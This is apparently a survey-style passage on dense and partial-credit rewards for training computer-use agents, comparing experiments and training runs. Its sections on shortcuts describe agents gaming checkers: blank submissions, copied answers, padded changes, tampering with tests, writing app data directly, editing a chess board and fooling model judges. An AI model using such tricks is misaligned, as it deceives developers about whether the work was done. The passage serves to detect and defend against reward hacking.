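- Completing the task and saying so earns 2 points. Running out of steps costs 0.75, and falsely claiming completion costs 1.
- An approved step still earns 1 point, but continuing after the task is complete costs 2.
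- When training adds up the rewards that follow an action, each later step reward counts half as much as the one before it. The final reward keeps its full value.

The halving means that step rewards can never add up to more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 points, the same as one completed task. Measured from the first step, the two rewards compare like this:

| Attempt, with every step approved | Original reward | Repaired reward |
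|---|---|---|
| Completes the task in 8 steps | 18 | 3.99 |
| Takes 30 steps and never finishes | 30 | 1.25 |
| Completes the task on step 30 | 40 | 4.00 |

The failed attempt no longer beats the quick success, but an agent can still gain a little by delaying. An agent one step from the end receives 3 more points if it finishes immediately, and almost 4 if it first takes several unnecessary steps that the judge approves. The judge has instructions to reject unproductive loops, so the fix still depends partly on how well the judge recognises them.

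The penalties for claiming success have a similar weakness. On the final rewards alone, an agent on its last step does better to claim completion whenever it estimates more than a one-in-twelve chance that the claim is true, because it loses 0.75 for certain if it doesn't make the claim.

Duan and colleagues also switched from GRPO to PPO at the same time, so their results don't show which change mattered most.

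### Episodes that keep growing

Rewarding passed checks can also lengthen attempts, even without step rewards. In T1, each additional passed check earns 0.05 and additional turns carry no penalty, so an agent can gain by continuing as long as it might pass another check. Yang and colleagues saw turn counts grow out of control in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. They tried several ways of adjusting the reward to account for length. One of them, an additive length penalty, did not help, and attempts grew past 50 turns without levelling off. It isn't clear why the penalty failed.

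The reward in the main run, which used the 122-billion-parameter model, did not include length, but the researchers monitored the number of turns. The average rose from 10.4 to about 20.7 and levelled off after step 60. Rewards and success on held-out tasks also improved during the run, so at least some of the extra turns were probably useful.

Not all of T1's turns were useful. In the final evaluation, it averaged 94.4 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning. On six representative tasks that it failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a longer context and could reason before acting, but hundreds of turns without a solution suggest that T1 hadn't learned when to give up or change its approach.

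Attempts can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the reward. In another of Yang and colleagues' runs, the agent was supposed to summarise its history when its context filled up, but 98.3% of the full summaries failed because of a mismatch in length settings. The agent kept only a fragment of its history and repeated work, so the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have lowered the reward for these longer attempts without restoring the lost history. Developers who see attempts getting longer should therefore read some of them before changing the reward.

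### Credit without the work

Other shortcuts exploit the checks themselves. Shi and colleagues list several from their audits of office tasks. The defences for the first and third below are suggestions based on the fault each one exploits, and the rest are close to what Scale AI does or recommends.

| Shortcut | Why it earns credit | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a blank template or the original file | Many checks are already true, and some such submissions score over 80% | Score the untouched files and require 0 |
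| Copy the expected values | The checker compares files with a reference | Recompute the results from the submitted work |
| Copy sentences from the instruction into the report | The checker rewards overlapping words | Score a document that contains only the instruction |
| Fill the document with unlabelled numbers | The checker searches for a number anywhere in the text | Check the number together with its label or position |
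| Repeat one figure in the spreadsheet, report and slides | Each file has its own check for the same fact | Merge the repeated checks |

The last of these is the problem of redundant checks again, and it distorts the score even when the agent is honest.

Hu and colleagues test for such shortcuts automatically. Every TEV-Gym environment must withstand 14 cheating strategies, called probes. A program applies each one to the starting files and scores the result. The strategies include:

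- submitting empty output;
- submitting files that have the right format but almost no content;
- copying the input files to the output folder;
- hard-coding the answer from one randomly generated version of the task;
- looking for private files or using file paths that lead outside the workspace.

Every probe must score exactly 0 from both the strict checker, which decides whether the attempt passes, and the progress scorer. The second condition is the important one for partial credit, because a progress scorer might give 10% to a file that has the right columns and no data, which a strict checker can easily reject. If every other attempt in the group scored 0, GRPO would give the attempt that produced this file the highest advantage.

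The probes start from untouched files, so they don't cover an agent that does half the work honestly and fakes the rest. Another test partly fills this gap. A program takes a correct solution and breaks what one component of the score measures at a time, and that component must fall. For instance, when the program makes the totals wrong, the score for correct totals must fall.

Prerequisites also help, because they remove the reward for faking a late stage while skipping the early ones.

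Finally, the progress scorer shares no code with the strict checker, so an agent that exploits a bug in the scorer can earn at most 0.25 from it, not the full point for passing. This protection is weaker on hard tasks, where the progress scorer often determines the whole update. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO agents collapse when such a score is poorly aligned with the task. The scorer and checker can also share a mistake if both were written from the same specification.

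T1's defence comes earlier, when developers choose the tasks. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reviewed each candidate and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution or tests too weak to establish that the goal had been met. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, it accepted 5,902, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. Yang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks, which can reveal hidden requirements but can't strengthen weak tests, and reviewed those tasks again. They didn't measure how many exploitable tasks remained.

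### Padding

If a checker rewards correct changes but doesn't penalize extra ones, an agent can get full marks by making more changes than the task requires. Suppose an agent has to add the tag "Travel" to three photos in a library of forty. If the checker runs only three checks, one for the tag on each of those photos, an agent that tags all forty gets full marks.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a reward does to training, though on a task outside computer use. A rule-based gate allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations, and a language model has to name the features that caused the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision and so calculate the true score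 of every answer, which is rarely possible.

The true reward combines precision (the share of the named features that decided the case) and recall (the share of the deciding features that the model named). If three features decided the case and the model names those three along with five others, recall is perfect but precision is only 3/8, and the combined score is about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with a weaker reward, which asked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Extra features cost nothing, so the same answer would get full marks. They scored every answer with the exact reward as well, without using it for training:

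| Reward used in training | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Named features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Named features include those that matter | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision is correct | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The true score before this training was 0.731. Both rewards that ignored extra features looked excellent while the explanations got worse and the model began to name more features. Rewarding only the correct decision did less damage but taught the model almost nothing. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no training signal.

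The sufficiency reward ended below the exact reward in all ten further runs with other models and settings, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the gap varied too much to predict.

One faulty reward caused no harm. It didn't distinguish between certain related features, but training with it still reached true scores of 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs because it usually ranked the better explanation first. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each reward scored the worse of two prepared answers higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 20.8% for the sufficiency reward and 3% for the harmless one. Developers of a computer-use checker could run the same test on pairs of final states. For the photo task, one pair would be a library with three tagged photos and one with forty.

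The simplest defence against padding is to test for extras, for instance by requiring exactly three tagged photos. In Gaia2, Froger and colleagues similarly require the number of state-changing actions to match the reference solution. Such rules can wrongly fail an agent that has a legitimate reason to make another change.

### Which false passes training amplifies

In Zhang's experiments with weak coding tests, described earlier, training didn't make wrong programs more common. Other experiments have found the opposite. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the result depends on how many tasks accept the same mistake.

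One experiment used a setting small enough to calculate exactly, in which a tiny neural network with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The number of false passes stays fixed, and only how much they overlap varies, from each problem having its own accepted wrong answer to all 64 accepting the same one, such as 97.

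Before training, wrong answers accounted for an average of 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, they accounted for 2.5% when each problem accepted its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all problems accepted the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

This happens because one network answers all the problems. If every problem accepts 97, each reward for 97 makes the network more likely to give that answer on all of them. If only one problem accepts it, training on the other 63 makes the network less likely to give it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the amount of overlap no longer mattered.

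The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the experiment's margin of error, and whether a mistake becomes more or less common depends partly on the learning rate. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight. Training reduced the share of wrong answers by about 10 percentage points when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but increased it by 66 points when all the problems accepted the same one. Training switched from reducing the share to increasing it when about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer.

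Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to the checker that each removed the same number of false passes. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that differed between problems. Removing the shared answer led to accuracy 8 points higher than the other repair at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. The checker reported a reward of at least 97.3% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward wouldn't have noticed the difference.

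If this carries over to computer use, faults in shared checker code deserve attention first. OpenComputer's automatic save is a possible example, because it can hide an agent's failure to save in every task for an application. Training would then do little to preserve the habit of saving. A fault in one task's checker would matter less, because other tasks would still penalise the same behaviour.

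Shortcuts that work everywhere may also affect how an agent behaves outside its training tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that reward hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

### The judged part of a checker

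When a checker combines programs with a model judge, the judge may be easier to exploit. During training, an agent found a weakness in the model-judged part of Gaia2's checker and received passes it hadn't earned. Froger and colleagues have since added checks against this kind of manipulation.

Their tests also show that the exact comparisons prevent many false passes. Nearly all the labelled attempts that the full checker accepted were correct. When a language model judged the same attempts alone, only 53% of those it accepted were correct, so nearly half of its passes would have rewarded failed attempts. The judge would probably have done worse against an agent trained to fool it, which these tests didn't include.

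### Protecting the checker and watching the agent

An agent that can run commands may be able to access the checker. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that T1's tests run inside the environment the agent controls and that nothing detects tampering. They suggest making the test files read-only and verifying their checksums, short codes that change if a file changes. Hu and colleagues keep the grading code and reference answers out of the agent's workspace.

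An agent might also cheat in an imitation web application by changing its data directly. CUA-Gym-Hub's applications accept a new state over the same kind of connection that a browser uses, so an agent that learned to send such a request could write a finished laptop order into the shop's data. A checker that read only the final state would accept the order as a correct purchase. Shi and colleagues cite a comparable case, in which an agent that was supposed to beat a chess engine edited the board until the engine resigned. Developers can block the agent's access to the connection, or compare the new order with the log of actions on the website.

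Monitoring is the only defence that can catch a shortcut nobody anticipated, provided it measures the right thing. In Arunkumar and colleagues' padding runs, the number of named features rose while word counts stayed ordinary, so a length limit would have missed the problem. Turn counts revealed the growth in T1's attempts, but they wouldn't reveal an agent that copied an answer file in a single command. Catching that requires searching the action log for access to files the task doesn't need.

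A more general way to detect shortcuts is to track a second score that isn't used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the second score falls, the agent has probably found a shortcut. Developers rarely have an exact reward like the one for the authorisation gates, but they can run a slower, stricter checker on some attempts or have people label a sample.

Giving a reward of 0 to an attempt that fails such a review removes the incentive to repeat that shortcut, but it also makes the monitor part of the reward. The agent may then learn a version of the shortcut that the monitor misses, so it is safer to fix the underlying weakness and keep at least one test that never affects training.

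## Experiments that compare dense with sparse reward

Partial credit gives agents more ways to exploit the reward, so developers need to know how much it improves training. Each experiment below trains the same starting model on the same tasks and changes the reward or the rule that divides credit among actions. Developers can't isolate the effect of these changes by comparing published success rates, because the agents usually also differ in their starting models, tasks and training time.

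Only one of the computer-use experiments uses a program that inspects the agent's work to compute the dense reward, and the tasks in that experiment use a terminal. The phone experiments use model judges or compare descriptions of actions, so they are indirect evidence about checkers.

### Partial credit on terminal tasks

Hu and colleagues compared rewards for their terminal agent, TEV, by training the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 264 of the smallest TEV-Gym tasks. Every training step used 24 attempts at each of eight tasks. One run rewarded only passes. Three others also used the potential, a score for how much of a task is done. The test was 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts per task. These tasks have their own graders, which also give partial credit.

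| Reward in training | Average score | Average of best attempts | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Pass or fail | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Change in potential, same turns compared | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Change in potential, all turns pooled | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Potential itself, paid after every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

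Training on passes alone left the average score unchanged, while each dense reward raised it by 0.03 or 0.04. Over 18 tasks, an average gain of 0.04 totals about 0.7 points, and a perfect solution to one task scores 1.

With the best dense reward, the share of attempts that solved a task completely rose only from 6% to 7%, about one more attempt out of 90. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from one to two, which Hu and colleagues describe as an 83% improvement. They used one random seed, so the extra task could easily be luck. Compared with the untrained model, the average score doubled from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics and science but fell from 0.59 to 0.56 in coding and systems.

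The difference in compute time is larger. Training replaced any group of attempts that all received the same reward. A step took about 31 minutes on 32 GPUs with the pass-or-fail reward and about 17 minutes with the best dense reward. All three dense versions took between 35% and 46% less time per step. The total time saved also depends on how many steps each run needs.

Because of this replacement, the pass-or-fail run had as many usable groups in each update as the other runs, but all of its groups came from tasks that the agent sometimes passed. The dense runs could also learn from tasks that the agent always failed, which may be why their average scores improved.

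The experiment doesn't separate the two meanings of "dense", because all three dense rewards are graded and also arrive turn by turn. A run that gave every turn the same graded final score would show how much the timing adds, but the experiment didn't include one. The three dense versions had similar average scores, so the way of assigning credit made little difference to that measure, but the version that compared the same turns scored highest when only the best of five attempts counted.

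Hu and colleagues also say that dense reward had a greater advantage over sparse reward for a 27-billion-parameter model, but they give no scores for a sparse-reward run at that size. The 27B model did improve with the dense reward, but without a sparse-reward run for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from making the reward dense.

### Milestones on Android

Zheng and colleagues tested ADMIRE, which rewards an agent for reaching milestones taken from its own successful attempts. They trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL in AndroidWorld's apps. Each training round used eight attempts at each of four tasks, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

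The experiment compared three rewards. The outcome reward was AndroidWorld's programmatic check of whether the agent completed the task. The process reward was GPT-4o's judgment of whether each step helped. The third was ADMIRE, which adds milestone rewards to the outcome reward. The experiment also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small tasks outside the training environment.

| Reward in training | AndroidWorld, 3B model | AndroidWorld, 7B model | MobileMiniWob++, 3B model | MobileMiniWob++, 7B model |
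|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.1% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Process | 27.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

The milestone reward scored highest in all four columns. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, it beat the outcome reward by five tasks for each model (36 to 31 for the smaller model and 51 to 46 for the larger). Zheng and colleagues mark the milestone results as statistically significant. The difference between 51 and 46 successes would not be significant in a simple comparison, so their test presumably used repeated runs or compared the agent with the untrained model.

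The process reward was also dense, but on AndroidWorld it helped the 7B model less than the outcome reward did, so more feedback isn't enough if the feedback is poor.

The gap on hard tasks looks dramatic in percentages. The 7B model solved 14.3% of them before training, 9.5% after training with the outcome reward and 19.0% after training with milestones. The published percentages fit 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks, which add up to 116. On that assumption, the agents solved these numbers of tasks:

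| Difficulty | Outcome reward | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (63 tasks) | 33 | 38 |
| Medium (32 tasks) | 7 | 9 |
| Hard (21 tasks) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 51 |

On hard tasks, the milestone agent therefore leads by two. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward damaged the model's existing abilities, but the model solved only one fewer hard task after training with that reward than before. The drop from 57.6% to 51.1% on MobileMiniWob++ is stronger evidence of damage.

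The totals also don't fully match the main results. The milestone agent's 51 tasks agree with its score of 44.0%, but the outcome agent's 42 tasks would be 36.2%, not 39.7%. The two sets of figures may come from separate evaluations. If so, the outcome agent's score varied by four tasks between them, almost as much as the five-task gap between the two agents in the main results.

A second set of experiments gives more consistent support. Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, with three training methods. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. The table shows how often the agent bought exactly what the instruction asked for:

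| Training method | Outcome reward | Process reward | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 51.7% | 57.0% |
| RLOO | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.3% |
| DAPO | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |

Milestones raised success by six to seven percentage points over the outcome reward with every method, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on GRPO. Switching from GRPO to DAPO mattered more, raising success by almost 22 points with the plain outcome reward. DAPO may have helped partly because it removes useless groups, which is also a main purpose of dense reward.

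WebShop also gives partial marks for a purchase that matches some of the requested attributes. With RLOO, the average score was almost the same with milestones (80.7) as without them (80.5), even though complete successes rose by more than six points. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on terminal tasks, where the average rose but complete solutions barely did. A change in one measure therefore doesn't reliably indicate a similar change in the other.

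### Which parts of the milestone reward helped

Zheng and colleagues changed parts of ADMIRE's reward to find out where its advantage comes from. It could come from giving failed attempts partial credit, from rewarding particular steps, or from information about the apps that GPT-4o includes when it writes the milestones.

Removing the progress score that every step of a failed attempt shares, and keeping only the bonuses for reaching milestones, reduced performance more than any other change. This suggests that grading failures was more important than identifying the exact steps that made progress. Adding the same score to successful attempts also reduced performance, which supports rewarding only their milestone steps.

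Updating the milestones also helped on AndroidWorld. The 7B model solved 48 tasks (41.4%) with a fixed list written by people and 51 (44.0%) when GPT-4o kept revising the list, compared with 46 with the outcome reward. The 3B model solved 33 tasks with the fixed list, 36 with the revised list and 31 with the outcome reward. For both models, revising the list therefore accounted for three of the five tasks gained over the outcome reward.

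The task of deleting a note in Markor, a text editor, shows why. As the agent learned the task, it moved away from the route described by the fixed milestones. It kept reaching the first two of the four milestones but rarely reached the last two, so it lost much of the dense reward. With revised milestones, it continued to reach all four.

The result differs on MobileMiniWob++, where the 7B model reached 63.0% success with the fixed human list and 61.1% with revised milestones. A checker that tests the final result would avoid much of this problem.

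Zheng and colleagues also varied the initial weight of the milestone reward. AndroidWorld success peaked at 44.0% with a weight of 0.3, stayed similarly high up to 0.75, and declined at 0.9, probably because the milestone reward began to compete with the goal of finishing the task. Their reward also credits success and treats failed attempts differently, so these results don't show how much weight a checker's partial score should have.

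Training with milestones was also much faster than having GPT-4o judge every step. A round took an average of 167 seconds with the outcome reward, 188 with milestones and 388 with GPT-4o as the judge. The lightweight text comparison was wrong on about 19% of 500 sampled pairs of milestones and actions. An imperfect progress signal can apparently still help, at least when a separate program decides whether the agent succeeded.

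### Step rewards on iPhone apps

Duan and colleagues at Apple tested a different kind of dense reward by training an 8-billion-parameter agent on real iPhone apps with PPO, using the repaired reward described earlier. In one run, a model judge scored only the whole attempt, while the other run added a second judge that scored every step. Both runs started from a model trained on human demonstrations.

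The agents were tested on UINavBench (real iPhone apps), iOSWorld (imitation iPhone apps), and AndroidWorld. One pass through the training tasks took 168 updates.

| Benchmark | Before training | Final reward only, 168 updates | Final reward only, 336 updates | Step rewards added, 168 updates | Step rewards added, 336 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UINavBench | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% | 25.5% | 32.4% |
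| AndroidWorld | 4.7% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 20.7% | 32.8% |
| iOSWorld | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Step rewards helped substantially on two of the three benchmarks. The 13-point lead on AndroidWorld corresponds to 38 solved tasks against 23. The choice of test tasks alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but chance differences between the two training runs could account for part of it. The agents had no reinforcement learning on Android, so the benefit extended beyond the apps they had practised on.

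On iOSWorld, the agent trained with step rewards did worse, solving only three of 133 tasks, compared with ten for the other agent. Duan and colleagues noticed that later versions of their agents sometimes confused an imitation app with a real app of the same name. The agents then tried to install the real one or searched for the service in a web browser. This may explain some of the failures, but an agent can also get worse elsewhere while improving on its training apps.

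The benefit of step rewards took time to appear. After 70 updates, the agent with step rewards scored 14.7% on UINavBench, below its score before training, while the agent with only the final reward scored 17.6% after 75 updates. Duan and colleagues say that step rewards achieved in one pass what the final reward achieved in two. Their figures support this for UINavBench and AndroidWorld but not for iOSWorld, where the scores were 6.0% and 7.5% respectively.

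This comparison is better evidence about step rewards than about partial credit from a checker. The reward for the whole attempt can already differ between several outcomes, such as running out of steps and falsely claiming success. Adding step rewards changes the timing of the reward. It also changes the total, because a failed attempt with many approved steps scores higher than one with few.

### Changing the credit rule

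Developers can also keep the reward for an attempt but change how training divides it among the actions. To do this, Tang and colleagues replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. They trained MAI-UI-2B, a 2-billion-parameter phone agent, in 64 Android emulators and tested it on 117 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark.

The untrained agent solved 13 tasks (11.1%). Training raised this to 17 (14.5%) with GRPO and 20 (17.1%) with GiGPO. GiGPO's lead over GRPO is therefore three tasks, and two equally good agents could easily differ by that much on a test of this size.

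The two runs may also differ in more than the credit rule. Tang and colleagues label the GRPO reward as binary and the GiGPO reward as dense, and their system includes a model judge that scores individual steps. If the GRPO run didn't use that judge, the reward changed along with the credit rule. Both runs use the same check for whether the agent completed the task, so the result isn't evidence about partial credit from checkers.

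GiGPO relies on states shared between attempts, but Duan and colleagues found that identical screens almost never recurred in their groups of four or eight attempts at an iPhone task. They therefore built GiGPPO, which keeps the same rewards but gives PPO's critic information about the most similar screen from another attempt at the task.

On UINavBench, the agent trained with GiGPPO scored 21.6% after 75 updates, while the one trained with ordinary PPO scored 14.7% after 70. GiGPPO still led after 168 updates, by 30.4% to 25.5%, but trailed after 336, by 28.4% to 32.4%. Final scores on AndroidWorld were nearly equal. On iOSWorld, the GiGPPO agent solved 13 tasks and the PPO agent solved three. Giving the critic better information may have sped up learning, but it didn't consistently produce a better final agent.

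### A counterexample from robotics

An experiment with simulated robot arms shows that the benefit of a denser reward can depend on the rule for assigning credit. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on ten long manipulation tasks from the LIBERO-LONG benchmark, each made up of several subtasks. They compared a success-or-failure reward, a reward for each completed subtask, and a still denser reward for progress within subtasks. A small learned model estimated this progress from images and actions.

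The experiments tested each reward with ordinary PPO and with SAPO, the paper's own method. In ordinary PPO, a late failure can lower the credit for earlier actions that were correct. For example, if an agent chose the right laptop and then entered the wrong address, training might also discourage the choice of laptop. SAPO weakens this effect when the failure belongs to a later subtask.

| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
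|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Completed subtasks | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Progress within subtasks | 81.8% | 89.0% |

With SAPO, the subtask reward beat the denser one by 0.4 points, or two trials out of 500 (50 for each of the ten tasks). With PPO, the denser reward was ahead by eight trials. The experiment therefore shows that adding more reward signals may bring no further benefit, but not that subtask rewards are better in general.

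Changing the credit rule helped much more than making the reward denser. Switching from PPO to SAPO added 9.6 points with the success-or-failure reward, while the denser rewards added at most 3.6 points with PPO. These robots had much higher success rates than the phone agents, and their rewards didn't come from software state, so the same comparison could turn out differently for computer use.

### When density should help

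Dense reward should help most when an agent almost never succeeds but its failures differ in how far they get. With a success-or-failure reward, GRPO can't learn from groups that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes is:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Chance of success per attempt | Usable groups of 8 | Usable groups of 24 |
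|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 10% | 57% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 71% |
| 99% | 8% | 21% |

Partial credit can make many of the useless groups in the first rows useful for training. The last two rows have just as many useless groups, but nearly all of their attempts succeed, and partial credit can't separate attempts that pass every check. A developer could instead reward something else, such as finishing in fewer steps, or move on to harder tasks.

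Larger groups of attempts reduce the need for partial credit. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, tripling the attempts per task from eight to 24 raises the share of usable groups from 34% to 71%. A dense reward may require less compute if a reliable progress score already exists.

These figures assume that every task is equally hard. Hu and colleagues cite a finding from SETA, a collection of generated terminal tasks, that rewards varied between attempts on only about half of the tasks when each attempt was scored as a success or failure. Developers can check for this before training by running a few attempts at each task and counting the tasks on which every attempt scores zero.

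Dense reward won't help much if all the failed attempts stop at the same point, or if the score is only weakly related to success. ADMIRE also can't give milestone rewards for a task until the agent has succeeded at it once. The agent had succeeded at least once on 83.8% of its training tasks by the 100th round of training, and on 92.7% by the end. It never received a milestone reward on the remaining tasks, which were presumably among the hardest.

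This may be why ADMIRE's results don't clearly show a larger benefit on harder tasks. Based on the inferred task counts, milestones beat the outcome reward by about 8 percentage points on easy tasks, 6 on medium ones and 10 on hard ones. These figures are too close to show a trend, given that there were only 21 hard tasks. The robot results fit the prediction somewhat better. Rewarding progress within subtasks added 3.6 points when the sparse-reward agent succeeded 78.2% of the time, but only 1.2 points when it succeeded 87.8% of the time, though the second agent also had less room to improve.

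If dense reward is mostly useful early on, developers might do better to reduce it as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues argue for this in robots, because rewards for small gains can eventually distract a robot from completing its task. With SAPO, gradually reducing the progress reward raised success from 89.0% to 89.6%, a difference of three trials. In ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues reduce the weight of the milestone reward by 1% per round, so about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. When they kept the weight constant, performance didn't fall, and on MobileMiniWob++ it rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.0%. Their milestones changed along with the agent, which may have kept them useful for longer than fixed checks would be.

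## Training runs built on graded checkers

Developers have also used graded checkers in training runs much larger than most of these experiments, and their agents improved substantially. But these runs changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

The table lists the main results, along with ComputerRL, which rewarded only success. T1 and TEV-27B work from a terminal, and the other agents use a graphical interface.

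| Agent | Reward in training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trained on InfiniteWeb | Graded | OSWorld-Verified | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| CUA-Gym-A3B | Graded | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym-A17B | Graded | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| T1 | Graded | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| TEV-27B | Graded and per-step | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.4% | 79.4% |
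| ComputerRL-9B | Success or failure | OSWorld | About 29% | 48.9% |

The "before" scores for T1 and ComputerRL come from models that had already been trained on examples of successful work, while those for CUA-Gym come from the original models.

### Gains outside the training tasks

InfiniteWeb trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 600 tasks from its generated websites, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. The agent's success rate rose from 23.0% to 28.7% on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on the phone tasks of MobileWorld, although the training included no phone apps.

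The training included no desktop applications either, and gains on them were uneven. Success rose from 22.9% to 36.9% in the Chrome browser and from 51.9% to 69.2% in GIMP, an image editor, but barely changed in LibreOffice's spreadsheet and presentation programs. This pattern suggests that the agent learned general habits for operating software more than the details of particular applications.

To see what those habits were, Zhang and colleagues looked at tasks that the original model failed in every run and the trained model always solved. One task was to install Spotify. The original model searched for it in the software centre, then reported that it had finished without clicking "Install". The trained model clicked the button, entered the password and waited for the installation to finish. Partial credit can reward stopping early, so it is encouraging that the trained model got better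 at finishing. But these tasks were selected because the trained model improved on them, so they don't show how often it still stopped early.

Wang and colleagues trained two larger models on CUA-Gym tasks. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 billion of 35 billion in the smaller model and 17 billion of 397 billion in the larger. After training, the smaller model solved about 28 more tasks on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger about 38 more. The test tasks were new to the models, but some of the software was the same as in training. CUA-Gym includes tasks in LibreOffice Calc and VS Code, where the smaller model made some of its largest gains.

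WebArena is a harder test of transfer because its websites don't overlap with CUA-Gym's imitation applications. The smaller model's success rate there rose from 40.8% to 44.5%, and the larger model's rose from 54.0% to 56.0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their largest runs used a single random seed, so chance could explain much of the 2.0-point gain.

These benchmarks have their own graders, so an agent that had only learned to exploit the training checkers would not be expected to improve on them. The gains are therefore good evidence that programmatic rewards can teach real skills, even when language models write the checkers. The checkers didn't have to be perfect for this, as people who reviewed 100 InfiniteWeb tasks together with their checkers passed 95 of them.

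The CUA-Gym runs also show that training on graded checkers works at scale. Training used 2,000 virtual machines in parallel and took about five days per model. The smaller run needed about 23,000 GPU-hours and the larger about 61,000, which explains why each was run with only one seed.

The terminal agents improved on unfamiliar tasks too. Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised T1's success rate from 28.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate set of 100 tasks. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit on 46 long tasks, its average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9.

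Hu and colleagues trained TEV-27B on all the TEV-Gym environments. On the 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, its average score rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from three to five. On subsets of two harder benchmarks, the share of successful attempts rose from 9% to 14% for Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 4% to 10% for Terminal-Bench 4.0. There is no score for a model of this size trained with sparse rewards for comparison.

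Training a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with the same method raised its success rate per attempt on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 subset from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. Training seems to have made this model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. A model can also learn from such tasks with a success-or-failure reward, so dense reward may not have been essential there.

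### The effect of more tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on smaller sets of InfiniteWeb tasks:

| Training tasks | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| 200 | 27.3% | 25.3% |
| 400 | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| 600 | 31.4% | 28.7% |

Each figure averages three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.4 points. Scores rose with every increase in the number of tasks, although each additional 200 tasks helped a little less than the last. If the agents with more tasks also trained for more updates, the extra training may explain some of the gain.

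Wang and colleagues compared training on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 CUA-Gym tasks. Every run started from the same version of the smaller model, which scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, and used the same training settings. The agent trained on 12,000 tasks improved sooner, reached the highest score and showed no sign of levelling off when the comparison ended. The other two levelled off closer to 53%.

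One possible reason is repetition. Each training step used 128 tasks, so an agent would go through the smallest set in about 11 steps and the largest in about 94. An agent that repeatedly sees the same tasks can improve on them without learning much that helps with others.

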